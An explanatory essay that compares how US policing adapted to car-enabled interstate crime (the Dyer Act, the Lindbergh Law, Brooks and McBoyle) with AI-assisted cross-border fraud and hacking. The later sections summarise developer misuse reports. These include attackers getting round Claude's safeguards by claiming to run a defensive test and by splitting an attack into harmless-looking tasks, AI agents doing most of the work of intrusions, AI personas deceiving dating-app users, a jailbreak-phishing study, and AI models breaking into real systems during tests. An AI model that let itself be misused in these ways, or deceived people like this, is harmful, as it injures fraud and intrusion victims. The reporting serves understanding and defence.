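# How US policing adapted to car-enabled interstate crime, and what carries over to AI-assisted offences

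## Why a state line could stop the police

Between 1910 and the mid-1930s, the United States changed how it policed crimes that crossed state borders. Cars had let thieves, kidnappers and bank robbers leave a city, county or state faster than local police could lawfully follow them. Congress and the states responded with new federal crimes, a larger federal investigative bureau, vehicle records and agreements between states. Governments now face a related difficulty with AI-assisted offences, meaning crimes in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system does part of the work, such as writing messages, imitating a voice or breaking into a computer. These crimes often cross national borders, and the offender need not travel. Whether the older measures offer any guidance depends on how cars hindered the police, which in turn depended on how the country divided up policing.

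### Who could arrest whom

Crime was a state matter because the Constitution's list of federal powers does not include a general power to define and punish it. Congress could punish counterfeiters and mail robbers, because money and the mail are federal subjects, but it had no similar basis for punishing ordinary violence and theft. As late as March 1932, Attorney General William Mitchell told radio listeners that murder, extortion, kidnapping and theft broke no federal law directly unless they happened somewhere under exclusive federal control, such as the District of Columbia (quoted in Mannheimer, 2020, *The Unusual Case of Anthony Chebatoris*).

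The states left most policing to their cities and counties, as the colonies had. Each force had a jurisdiction, the territory and subject matter over which it held legal authority. A city officer's power of arrest generally ended at the city limits and a sheriff's at the county line. Many states let an officer chasing a felon continue into the next county, but this permission generally ended at the state border. An officer who crossed that border had roughly the legal status of a private citizen.

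Few states had their own police force to cover the areas between towns. Pennsylvania set one up in 1905, but New York had none until 1917, and Missouri had no highway patrol until 1931. The federal government could do very little to help. In 1908 the Justice Department founded its Bureau of Investigation, later the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), with 35 men for 46 states. According to the department's own history, they had only a handful of federal laws to enforce.

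### What the car changed

This arrangement had been tolerable while most offenders moved slowly or took the train, since police could telegraph ahead to the next station along the line, but a driver could take any road. A 1919 writer quoted by the history blog Automobile and American Life pointed out that a stolen car was also the thief's means of getting away, so "escape is practically automatic".

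Cars also became common very quickly. The Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997) lists 468,500 registered motor vehicles in 1910, about 6.2 million in 1918 and 26.7 million in 1930. Many of the early figures are estimates, but no plausible error would change the trend. The total fell to 24.2 million in 1933, during the Depression, so the kidnapping scare of the early 1930s came when slightly fewer vehicles were registered than before.

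Car thefts rose as more people owned cars. The National Automobile Dealers' Association recorded 27,443 vehicles stolen in 28 cities in 1918 and 37,554 in 1921, figures that a newspaper printed in the summer of 1922 under the headline *Auto Thefts Are Growing*. The association concluded that thieves were outpacing the police and the legislatures. But thefts rose 37 per cent while registrations across the country rose 70 per cent, so if the 28 cities kept pace with the nation, any one car had become less likely to be stolen. Recovery did get worse, with 21 per cent of stolen vehicles never returned to their owners in 1918 and 29 per cent in 1920.

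In 1919, congressmen who wanted a federal law on car theft said that thieves favoured places near a state border. Automobile and American Life's *Automobile Theft and the 1920s City Scene* (2024) gives some of the figures they had, which offer mixed support for this claim. In 1918, St. Louis lost 2,241 cars and Kansas City 1,144, and both cities lie on the edge of Missouri. Chicago, with more than three times the population of St. Louis, lost only a few hundred more than St. Louis did. But Cleveland, which was about the size of St. Louis and is well inside Ohio, lost 2,076.

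Police also did poorly with the thefts they had full authority to investigate. In Detroit in 1928, thieves took 11,259 cars. Fewer than one theft in ten led to an arrest, and the courts convicted only a quarter of the people arrested, or at most about one conviction for every forty thefts. Los Angeles, a long drive from any state line, recovered 89 per cent of its stolen cars in the mid-1920s, which suggests joyriders more than organised rings. Most stolen cars probably never left their home state. The border mattered for the minority that did, which professional thieves had taken to sell.

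Cities set up special squads to find stolen cars, and police costs in cities of more than 30,000 people rose from about $38 million in 1903 to $184.5 million in 1927, according to Automobile and American Life's *The 1919 Dyer Act and the Curbing of Automobile Theft* (2014). Inflation and the growth of the cities account for a good part of that increase. The extra officers had no more power across a state line than the existing ones. Arch Mandel, who wrote about the car and the police in 1924, declared that "State lines have been eliminated by the automobile", but this was true only for thieves, because the police still had to stop at the border.

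### Over the bridge from St. Louis

St. Louis is on the west bank of the Mississippi, across the river from Illinois. According to Bomar's *The Lindbergh Law*, the city's mayor, police chief and Chamber of Commerce organised a committee in 1931 to seek a federal law against kidnapping. Early in 1932, the city's spokesmen explained to the House Judiciary Committee how an abduction there worked.

A gang of perhaps eight to twenty people would seize someone from a wealthy family and put him in a car. Representative John Cochran of Missouri, who had sponsored the House bill, said they then "cross over any one of five or six bridges, and are in Illinois". A St. Louis detective could follow them across, but in Illinois he could not search a house or make an arrest as a policeman. According to a Senate report on the companion bill, the first state's officers had "no authority to follow into the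 second State".

The detective could only ask the Illinois police for help, and by the time he had it, Bomar writes, the trail was cold. Meanwhile, the kidnappers could move their captive into a third state, where someone would have to ask for help again. If the family paid and the police later identified the men, Missouri still had to request their extradition, the formal transfer of an accused person from one state to another. It also had trouble bringing in witnesses from across the state line. Federal agents could not take over the case, because until June 1932 the only federal kidnapping statute dealt with people seized for slavery.

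Cleveland Newton, a former congressman who spoke for the St. Louis committee, testified that the police had always caught and punished kidnappers who kept a victim inside the city or the state. He also testified that police chiefs in 501 cities had reported 279 kidnappings for 1931, of which 44 crossed a state line, and that courts had convicted a total of 69 people across the 279 cases. Even if each conviction came from a separate in-state case, more than two-thirds of the 235 in-state kidnappings would have gone unpunished. Newton may have been speaking only of St. Louis, where his claim could be true. In his figures for the country as a whole, police failed to solve most kidnappings, and about one in six crossed a state line.

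Banks near state borders were also particularly vulnerable, Mannheimer writes, because robbers of the 1920s and 1930s relied on fast cars and short distances, and these banks offered the shortest distance to safety. The federal government had no role here either, since robbing even a national bank was not a federal crime until 1934.

### Authority, information and willingness

The St. Louis story combines three obstacles with different causes and remedies. The plainest is lack of authority. The detective on the bridge may know exactly where the car went and want to catch it, but he has no legal power to follow it into Illinois. Only a change in the law can solve this, by letting him cross, requiring Illinois to act for him, or making the journey itself an offence that officers with national powers can pursue.

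Police also lacked information, and this problem would have remained even if every state had let other states' police cross its borders. A constable in Illinois who stopped a car with Missouri plates had no ready way to learn that it was stolen. *How Federalism Built the FBI, Sustained Local Police* (Richman and Seo, 2022) describes how insurance companies filled part of the gap, because they paid for the losses. At first they posted reward notices within about 150 miles of a theft, roughly as far as an early car was likely to get on bad roads. In 1912, when no public body was doing so nationally, a group of insurers began to circulate a single list of all the stolen vehicles they had insured.

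Even officers who had the power and the facts to act sometimes did not, often because of money. A city gained little by hunting for another city's criminal, and Chief J. W. Higgins of Buffalo complained to other police chiefs in 1927 that their cities did not co-operate with Buffalo as fully as it did with them. J. Edgar Hoover, who had taken over the Bureau in 1924, expected local authorities to show "a very positive disinclination" to pay for cases in which no local person of any standing was involved. Hoover was arguing for his own agency's role, but Higgins had no such stake and described much the same problem.

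Bribed police were a worse problem than reluctant ones. Joseph Gerk, the St. Louis police chief, told the House committee that he had heard of officers who took monthly payments from gangsters. Kidnappers also took their victims to places where they had already bribed the local police, who would look away or warn them if officers from elsewhere found the hiding place. Letting police cross the state line does little to solve this, and neither does sharing a list of wanted men, since a bribed sheriff can read the list too. The remedy has to be an investigator who does not answer to the sheriff. This argument for federal action is separate from the one about borders, because it would also have applied to a corrupt county in the middle of a state.

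Police also sometimes had slower cars. Many departments in the Depression still drove the Ford Model A, which had about half the power of the new V-8 that Bonnie Parker and Clyde Barrow stole in Topeka in 1934, as Popular Science's *Will self-driving cars make police chases a thing of the past?* recounts. Better cars could fix this without any change in the law.

### How large the crime wave was

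Newspapers and politicians of the time spoke of a crime wave, but nobody could measure one. The National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement, which President Herbert Hoover had appointed in 1929, said in its *Report on Criminal Statistics* (1931) that no accurate data existed for the country as a whole. The police chiefs' association had begun to collect national returns only in January 1930, and the Bureau took over that September. The commission distrusted the way the Bureau presented the results, with a chart of monthly "crime trends" and no mention of its limits. It also thought it unwise to let any law enforcement agency compile the figures, because such agencies used them to ask for money.

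The surviving figures for the years before 1930 are partial tallies, many of them from people who wanted something done. Car theft is the best recorded crime, since insured owners had a reason to report it. But during the slump of 1921, police were finding "stolen" cars in quarries and rivers, apparently dumped there on the owners' orders for the insurance money. National totals are even less reliable. One insurance agent counted 60,145 stolen cars in 1921, which fits reasonably well with the 37,554 in the dealers' 28 cities. Estimates for 1925 run from 200,000 to 250,000, but registrations had not quite doubled since 1921, so such a large rise in theft is hard to believe.

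The gap is wider for kidnapping. Gerk estimated that there had been 3,000 cases nationally, according to the writer Katrina Gulliver, and KBIA's *'The Snatch Racket' Explores The 1930s Kidnapping Epidemic In America* (2021) repeats that figure for 1932. His own city's committee had given Congress a total of 279 for 1931. That count leaves out the countryside and the towns that did not reply, but Bomar suspected that it also included abductions with no ransom demand, which would make it too high as a count of the ransom kidnappings people feared. A standard police textbook of 1935 did not mention kidnapping. The victims, however, were rich and often famous, and their cases filled the papers. In March 1932 someone took the infant son of the aviator Charles Lindbergh from his New Jersey home, though the child never left the state. Three days after the kidnapping, the *New York Times* ran the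 headline "Kidnapping Wave Sweeps Nation".

State lines stopped the police in a minority of cases, and officers could describe in detail how. The number of cars that could carry an offender across a line had also grown more than fiftyfold in twenty years. This evidence does not establish that crime as a whole was rising.

### The main responses, 1910–1936

- **1910:** Congress passes the Mann Act, on taking women across state lines for prostitution.
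- **1912:** Insurers begin to pool their reports of stolen cars.
- **By 1919:** Nine states have laws requiring a certificate of title for a car.
- **October 1919:** Congress passes the National Motor Vehicle Theft Act, known as the Dyer Act.
- **July 1924:** The Bureau opens a national fingerprint division.
- **1928:** Detroit police begin regular radio broadcasts to patrol cars.
- **September 1930:** The Bureau takes over the collection of national crime statistics.
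- **June 1932:** Congress passes the Federal Kidnapping Act, and in July a law against sending threats by post.
- **November 1932:** The Bureau opens its crime laboratory.
- **May and June 1934:** Congress passes laws on bank robbery, flight across state lines, stolen property, racketeering and firearms, and consents in advance to agreements between states on crime.
- **1935:** The Bureau becomes the FBI and opens a training academy for local police.
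- **1936:** The commissioners who draft model laws for the states issue a revised Uniform Criminal Extradition Act.

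## What AI changes in fraud, hacking and cross-border crime

Most of the AI-assisted offences that police and AI companies have described are frauds, computer intrusions or misuse of AI services from abroad. In a fraud, an AI system can write the messages, keep the conversation going, translate it, or imitate the voice of the victim's grandchild or employer.

Hacking means entering a computer system without permission, usually to steal data or to lock the owner out and demand payment. AI can search for weak points, write the code to exploit them and sort through the stolen files. Some hackers now leave most of the job to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction.

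Many of the strongest AI models run on the developer's servers, so the developer can decide who may use them. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, does not offer them in China, Russia or Iran. People there still reach them through resellers, who open accounts under false names or use access keys stolen from customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes freelance programmers in Russia who got round the restrictions to write software for a swarm of armed drones, and Chinese security offices that used Claude to monitor dissidents. Car thieves sometimes bribed a sheriff, but they were not stealing on a state government's orders. Some of these AI users worked for their own governments, so the local police had no reason to stop them.

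One scheme can involve more than one of these offences, such as when a business in China uses an American AI model to deceive Americans. The offences all require someone who intends the crime, so they exclude the cases in 2026 when AI models broke into real computer systems during tests.

### What victims report

The FBI has collected public reports of online crime through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) since 2000. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026, was the first edition with a section on AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, so there are no earlier AI figures to compare it with. The averages below are the reported losses divided by the number of complaints.

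| | Complaints that mention AI | All complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 22,364 | 1,008,597 |
| Reported losses | $893 million | $20.877 billion |
| Average loss | $39,946 | $20,699 |
| Average loss, investment fraud only | about $145,100 | about $118,500 |
| Average loss, everything else | about $14,500 | about $13,100 |

In the FBI's figures, complaints that mentioned AI made up 2.2 per cent of all complaints and 4.3 per cent of losses. Their average loss was nearly twice as high, but mostly because they involved a different mix of crimes. Investment fraud, one of the costliest crimes, made up 19 per cent of complaints that mentioned AI, compared with 7 per cent of all complaints. Investment fraud victims who mentioned AI lost 22 per cent more than investment fraud victims in general. For all other crimes, the difference was 11 per cent.

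Even these smaller differences may have little to do with what the offenders did. The FBI marks a complaint as related to AI if it contains any reference to AI. A complaint from someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading program" would count even if the fraudster had typed every message by hand, while one from someone who spent a month messaging a chatbot without ever suspecting it would not.

The FBI believes that the second error is common, and it is probably right that its count misses many cases, since an imitation works only if the victim does not notice it. Its evidence is the gap between the $632 million lost in investment complaints linked to AI and the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud as a whole, which it says shows that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. But the gap would be just as large if most investment frauds used no AI.

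The count of complaints that mention AI is least useful for hacking. Only 144 of them were about what the FBI classes as cyber threats, such as company data breaches and ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). The 16 ransomware complaints reported no losses. An organisation that finds its files locked usually cannot tell whether a person or an AI agent broke in.

### What AI developers report

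A company that runs a hosted model can see more of the misuse, because the offender's instructions pass through its servers. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, have regularly published reports on the misuse they find.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal who targeted at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into their networks and steal data, then threatened to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The AI helped choose which data to take and analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand.

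Three months later, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a group it believes the Chinese state sponsors had tried to break into about thirty companies and government agencies, and had succeeded with a small number. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. The attackers told Claude that it was working for a security firm on a defensive test, and they divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. But Claude sometimes invented passwords or reported public information as secret.

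Anthropic's 2026 report includes a larger theft. An affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment for it, broke into a software supplier and took data from roughly 200 of its customers. AI agents did "nearly all of the work". The increase from 17 organisations to 200 in about a year is not clear evidence of rapid growth, because the affiliate broke into one company that held data for 200, and hackers were attacking suppliers in this way well before they had AI agents.

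The same report describes a much larger deception, in which a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. About three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas talking with at least 25,000 people. To reassure suspicious users, the studio paid real people to make the video calls that the AI could not.

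The companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its 2026 selection shows the most notable misuse it has found, not typical misuse. They also have mixed motives, because publishing cases can make a developer look vigilant and advertise what its model can do. Each company mainly sees how its own models are used. Nobody has a comparable view of open-weight models, because their files are public and anyone with suitable hardware can run them without the developer's knowledge. But companies with different products describe similar misuse. In 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers for Google, reported that a criminal had planned to attack many victims at once through a previously unknown software flaw. Google believes the criminal used AI to develop the attack, and said it was the first such case it had identified.

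### Whether AI makes a scam more convincing

Complaints and company reports cannot show whether AI makes fraudsters more successful, because they include no matching group of frauds for comparison. Researchers have to run experiments to find out. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of romance scams whose results appear in *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), compared an AI scam agent with human operators in week-long conversations. The AI obtained compliance 46 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the human operators. Popular safety filters for detecting harmful conversations caught none of the romance scam dialogues.

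This is a large difference, but doing what a new acquaintance asks during a study is a much smaller step than sending that person one's savings. A practised scammer might also have done better than the study's human operators. Still, AI should have an advantage in a week-long conversation, because it can reply at any hour and talk to many victims at once without neglecting any of them.

The evidence on single messages is less clear. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) reports mixed earlier findings on how persuasive AI-written phishing messages are. These messages try to trick people into opening a link or giving up a password. The paper's experiment gave the AI four levels of information about the recipient's workplace, then asked participants how convincing each message was and whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it. The participants knew the messages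 were simulated, so their answers are a poor guide to how many people would be fooled on an ordinary working day.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) tested AI-written phishing emails under more realistic conditions. Each of 108 older volunteers in California, who had agreed only to take part in a study of email behaviour, received one to three of the emails. Some clicked and landed on a page that explained the experiment. This showed that such emails can work on people who are not expecting them. But because AI wrote all of the emails, the test could not show whether a person would have written better ones.

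Fraudsters can gain from AI even if their messages get no better. If AI cuts the cost of writing and following up each message to almost nothing, they can approach far more people for the same money.

### Stolen cars and an investment fraud compared

In *Brooks v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court upheld Rae Brooks's federal conviction over stolen cars that had gone from Sioux City, Iowa, to Sioux Falls, South Dakota, about ninety miles north. It was an ordinary crime of the kind Congress had in mind in 1919. Sioux City is where Iowa meets Nebraska and South Dakota, so a thief could be out of reach of the Iowa police within minutes.

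Cryptocurrency investment fraud is an equally ordinary crime for the 2020s. According to the FBI, the scammer makes contact by text message, social media or dating app, then moves the conversation to a private messaging service. The victim meets a group of supposed experts there and sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading platform, which displays fake profits and encourages larger payments. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammers demand taxes and fees, then disappear. Americans reported $7.2 billion in losses to such schemes in 2025. AI can carry on thousands of these conversations at once, each worded differently, and produce videos in which a celebrity appears to recommend the investment.

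Organised groups in Southeast Asia run most of these frauds. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling schemes and to pose as police. The table compares a fraud of this type with the Sioux City thefts.

| Question | Cars taken from Sioux City | Investment fraud run from Cambodia |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the offender? | In Iowa for the theft, then in South Dakota with the car | In Cambodia throughout |
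| What crosses the border? | The car and its driver | Messages to the victim, and then the victim's money |
| How many victims can one offender reach? | One owner for each theft | Potentially thousands, if AI carries on the conversations |
| How fast is it? | Several hours' drive on the roads of the time | Seconds for a message, but often weeks before the last payment |
| What can police stop or seize? | The car | Money that is still in a bank account; phones, computers and buildings, if the Cambodian police act |

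The main difference is that the car moved offenders across borders, while a network lets them reach victims from home. Whoever took the cars had to be in Iowa at one point and in South Dakota at another, and each state's police had full authority over him while he was there. The Cambodian scammer is never in the victim's state or country, so police would have nobody to follow even if a law let them cross borders in pursuit.

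The other obstacles police faced in the 1920s remain, and some are worse. An officer in Sioux Falls who stopped a stolen car at least had the car, even if he could not find out who owned it. A detective in Iowa investigating a resident's $100,000 loss to an online scammer has a chat history with someone who probably gave a false name. Police in Cambodia may be able to find the scammer, but they have little reason to spend money on the search if all the victims live abroad. In 1927, Buffalo's police chief complained of much the same attitude in other American cities.

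Victims of fraud also take longer to realise they have lost anything. The owner of a stolen car usually knew by the next morning. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people who it believed were victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78 per cent of them did not know they were being cheated. Some were about to send more money, including one who was selling a house to invest another $500,000. Many scammers have weeks before anyone reports the crime, longer than the few hours a car thief needed.

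Stolen money is the closest equivalent to a stolen car, because it has to go somewhere and the offender wants to keep it. An FBI team asks banks to freeze fraudulent transfers before the recipient can move them on. In 2025 it tried this in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and froze $679 million, or 58 per cent. In one of these cases, a person in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a false account, and the FBI arranged for the bank to freeze it. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The bank recognised the account number, much as police might recognise a licence plate on a list of stolen cars, and the city's own bank recalled the transfer.

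This helps only when the victim pays through a bank and reports the fraud quickly. The $679 million was about 3 per cent of all losses reported that year. Cryptocurrency need not pass through a bank that can hold it, and complaints involving it accounted for nearly three-quarters of the AI-related losses.

Some online frauds still send a person across state lines. In 2025 the FBI received about 725 complaints of couriers collecting cash or gold from victims, with losses of $311.8 million. Police can follow a courier, arrest him and seize what he collected, much as they could with a car thief.

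A hosted AI model runs on its developer's machines, which may be in the victim's country even when the offender is not. The Chinese dating-app studio depended on American models and sent its requests through a server in the United States. In 1925 the thief's tool was the car, which left with him. An offender who uses a hosted model depends on a company that can close his account, although he can try to open another.

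### What criminals could already do without AI

A sceptic could reply that none of this needs AI. Fraudsters have called strangers in other countries for decades, and hackers have always been able to work from home. In December 2025, Indian police arrested six people over a call centre near Delhi that had cheated more than 600 Americans, mostly by posing as technical support staff or federal officials. The FBI's account of the case does not mention AI.

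The FBI's loss figures also support the sceptic. Reported losses more than doubled from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of that year. They then took three years to double again, to $20.9 billion. If AI had transformed online crime as a whole, the growth rate should have risen after 2022, and it did not.

The AI companies partly agree. OpenAI notes in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that romance scams were common long before AI. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Cambodian scam network and a hacker that used AI to make their existing methods more efficient, rather than building new ones around it. Anthropic writes that none of the hacking operations in its 2026 report depended on a wholly new technique. They relied on stolen passwords, phishing and outdated software.

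The border problem is older than AI, because telephones and the internet had already let offenders commit crimes without being at the scene. AI changes how much one offender can do from a distance and who can do it.

The dating apps give some idea of the change in volume. Their AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or roughly 170,000 a day. A person typing a message every thirty seconds for twelve hours a day would send 1,440, so the studio would have needed nearly 120 people working without a break. That is a large saving in labour for one business, but an organised gang could already find that many people. The FBI says the Southeast Asian groups use trafficking victims as forced labour.

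The lower skill requirement is probably the more important change, because it lets people commit crimes they otherwise could not. Anthropic found a criminal who sold ransomware to others for $400 to $1,200 and seems to have been unable to build its main components without Claude. It also found North Koreans who held remote jobs at large American companies to earn money for their government, though they could not write basic code or professional English unaided. North Korea used to spend years training people for this work. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the ability to organise AI systems to work together, rather than technical skill, now distinguished the most dangerous users from the rest.

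Language barriers used to protect many potential victims, because a gang could cheat only people whose language one of its members could write convincingly. State lines never gave car owners that protection. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for translation, scripts and impersonation. Another Cambodian group used it to pose as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. With competent translation always available, a gang can choose victims by how much money they have or how unlikely their police are to pursue the case.

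AI helps hackers most by making them faster. In one of the thefts that Anthropic investigated in 2026, the intruder went from a single stolen access key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. That leaves defenders little time to notice, and police who need another country's help even less time to act. This is not yet the normal pace of crime, since Anthropic was describing its most striking cases. People also still chose the targets and decided how to turn the stolen data into money.

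If AI takes over more of the work of fraud, police could also lose one of the few physical things they can still find, the scam centre. A centre full of forced labourers needs a building, guards, food and hundreds of telephones, and neighbours notice it. A gang that needs people only for the occasional video call could run the same fraud from a few apartments.

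## Federal crimes defined by crossing a state line, 1910–1934

The St. Louis committee wanted a national law against kidnapping, but the Constitution left ordinary theft and violence to the states. The Constitution's Commerce Clause did let Congress regulate commerce among the states. Between 1910 and 1934 Congress relied mainly on this clause to create federal crimes in which the offence was the journey across a state line.

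If a man steals a car in Missouri and drives it into Illinois, the theft breaks Missouri law, and Congress cannot punish it. But Congress may regulate movement between states, and by 1910 the courts accepted that it could do so by forbidding some kinds of movement. Congress can therefore make it a crime to take a car across a state line knowing that it is stolen. The crossing is then the jurisdictional element, the part of a federal crime that gives the federal government power to prosecute it, and the prosecutor has to prove it like any other part. Missouri's law against theft still applies, so both governments may prosecute the man.

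### From diseased cattle to the Mann Act

Congress first used this method on harmful goods. The Supreme Court accepted federal controls on diseased livestock in 1902, lottery tickets in 1903 and adulterated food in 1911. By then Congress had extended the method to people. Gillman, Graber and Whittington recount in *Hoke and Economides v. United States* that campaigners against prostitution had focused mostly on states and cities until sensational newspaper stories, books and films about women forced into "white slavery" won them wider support. The Mann Act of 1910 made it a crime to knowingly transport a woman or girl across a state line for prostitution or another "immoral purpose".

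The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Act in *Hoke & Economides v. United States* (1913). Prosecutors had charged Effie Hoke with persuading a woman in New Orleans, in November 1910, to travel to Texas for prostitution. The defence argued that the Act invaded powers reserved to the states and infringed the rights of citizens. The Court replied that commerce includes carrying people as well as goods, and that the right to travel between states does not include a right to use the journey as "a facility to do wrong". It held that Congress could use the kind of rules states use to police morals, provided that it applied them to movement between states.

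*Hoke* went further than the cattle and food cases. Diseased cattle do harm wherever they go, but an inspector would have found nothing wrong with a woman travelling by train, because only the purpose of the trip made it criminal. Congress needed that step before it could deal with stolen cars, which look and run like any others. The journey in *Hoke* was by rail, so the legal method already existed when cars created an urgent need for it.

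### The Dyer Act and the garage owner from Sioux Falls

Leonidas Dyer, a congressman from St. Louis, introduced the car theft bill in 1919, though the idea may have come from the insurers who paid for stolen cars. Automobile and American Life repeats one account in which a Chicago insurance investigator went to see Michael Doyle of the American Automobile Insurance Company in 1918, and Doyle knew Dyer. The association of police chiefs doubted that Congress had the power to act and suggested that every state pass the same law instead. Members of the House wondered how a federal law could punish a man for stealing a car.

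To convict under the Dyer Act, a prosecutor had to prove that the defendant took a motor vehicle across a state line or the national border, or caused someone else to take it, and that he knew it was stolen. The Act did not punish the theft itself. A second offence covered anyone who knowingly received, hid, stored or sold a stolen vehicle that was moving in interstate commerce. Each offence carried up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $5,000, or both. The ten-year maximum given in some summaries comes from a later version of the Act. The government could try the offender in any federal district through which he had taken the car.

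The case of Rae Brooks shows how useful it was to leave the theft itself out of the federal offence. Brooks, who owned a garage in Sioux Falls, brought two cars there from Sioux City, having obtained them after they were stolen. One, worth $1,000, had been stolen from a man in Omaha, Nebraska, in September 1921. The prosecution did not have to show who stole it or where, only that Brooks knew it was stolen when he took it across the state line. He was sentenced to 18 months.

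His lawyers argued that Congress had no power to pass the Act. Chief Justice William Howard Taft rejected this argument for the U.S. Supreme Court in 1925, citing the livestock, lottery, food and Mann Act cases to show that Congress may forbid people to use interstate commerce to promote dishonesty or spread harm to other states. The Court had struck down a ban on sending goods made by child labour from one state to another in *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), but Taft said that those goods were harmless to whoever bought them, so Congress had really been trying to regulate factories in the state they came from. He said that moving a stolen car to another state contributed to the harm, because it helped to hide the thieves' trail, took the car into another police jurisdiction and made it easier to sell safely at a good price.

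The distinction is less clear than Taft suggested. In the cases he cited, the harm mostly occurred at the destination, where other cattle would catch the disease or people would buy the lottery tickets. Brooks's victim was the owner in Omaha, who had lost his car before Brooks got it. But taking the car to South Dakota made the owner much less likely to get it back, and that was enough for the Court. In 1941 the Court overruled the child labour decision, so later Congresses did not have to worry about the distinction.

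Brooks had a better argument about the second offence. He said that if he did not learn the cars were stolen until after he reached Sioux Falls, hiding them there was a purely local crime. The Court did not have to decide this, because his convictions for transporting the cars supported the whole sentence. Taft accepted that the second offence applied only where hiding or storing the car was the last step in an interstate scheme to dispose of it. Congress removed most of this difficulty in 1984. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Motor Vehicle And Aircraft Theft* sets out the new wording, under which it is enough that the vehicle has crossed a state or national boundary since it was stolen.

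### A stolen aeroplane

The Dyer Act listed cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". The case of a man named McBoyle tested whether that wording included aeroplanes. A federal court sentenced him to three years in prison and a $2,000 fine for transporting a stolen aeroplane from Ottawa, Illinois, to Guymon, Oklahoma. An aeroplane is self-propelled and does not run on rails, and the appeal court upheld the conviction.

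In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, reversed a conviction under the 1919 National Motor Vehicle Theft Act for transporting a stolen aeroplane across state lines. He conceded that "vehicle" could include something that travels by air, but said that in everyday speech the word made people think of a thing moving on land. Congress had copied the Act's wording from state traffic laws, and its reports and debates on the bill never mentioned aeroplanes, although they were well known by 1919. Holmes thought it unlikely that criminals consult the law before they steal, but he still believed they should have fair warning in words that ordinary people would understand. He refused to extend the Act to aircraft merely on the theory that Congress might have chosen broader words if it had thought of them.

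The decision did not limit Congress's power. Congress could have covered aeroplanes in the 1919 Act by adding one word, but it did not add them until 1945. From 1934, its general law on stolen property, which covered any goods worth $5,000 or more, would presumably have applied to a thief who took an expensive aeroplane across a state line, but only the states could prosecute someone who took a cheaper one. A law that names a machine is clear about what it forbids, but it needs amending when offenders switch to a different machine. The 1934 law would not have needed amending, because it defined the crime by the theft, the value of the goods and the crossing of a state line.

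### The campaign for a kidnapping law

Campaigners for a federal kidnapping law cited the two earlier Acts as precedents. Walter Weisenberger, president of the St. Louis Chamber of Commerce, told the House Judiciary Committee that if driving a used car or taking a woman over a state border could be a federal offence, then stealing a child from its mother surely should be. Wealthy St. Louis families had particular reason to worry, because gangs had seized members of the families behind the Anheuser-Busch brewery and the International Shoe Company. Another witness, Robert Isham Randolph, thought the Depression had pushed bank robbers into kidnapping, since stolen bonds were hard to sell and ransoms were paid in cash.

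In December 1931 Representative John Cochran and Senator Roscoe Patterson, both of Missouri, introduced bills to punish anyone who took a kidnapped person across a state line. They met resistance in committee. Hatton Sumners of Texas, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, asked how long the constitutional system could last if the states' people left everything to the federal government instead of enforcing their own laws. Attorney General William Mitchell publicly refused to endorse the bill. He objected to the cost and had seen state authorities "shift the burden" whenever the federal government took on a crime. The House version also allowed the death penalty, which only six states did for kidnapping. Bomar thought the bills might well have died in committee but for the Lindbergh kidnapping in New Jersey.

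Sumners's committee approved the bill on 2 March 1932, the day after the Lindbergh baby disappeared. Felix Frankfurter, a Harvard law professor who later sat on the Supreme Court, opposed it in a speech that week, arguing that the federal code already contained too many laws that did not belong there. Cochran went on national radio to argue that once mothers were afraid to send their children to school, it was time to forget about states' rights. Congress then waited, because some members feared that a heavy new penalty would make the kidnappers less likely to return the child alive. That reason for waiting ended on 12 May, when a passer-by found the baby's body near the Lindbergh home.

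The Lindbergh kidnapping prompted Congress to pass the Federal Kidnapping Act, often called the Lindbergh Law, but the Act would not have covered that crime because the baby had never left New Jersey. Attorney General Mitchell pointed this out to President Hoover in June 1932, yet advised him to sign the bill because Congress strongly favoured it. Hoover reluctantly signed it, five months before a presidential election. The Act set a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The House had given up the death penalty to get the bill through the Senate.

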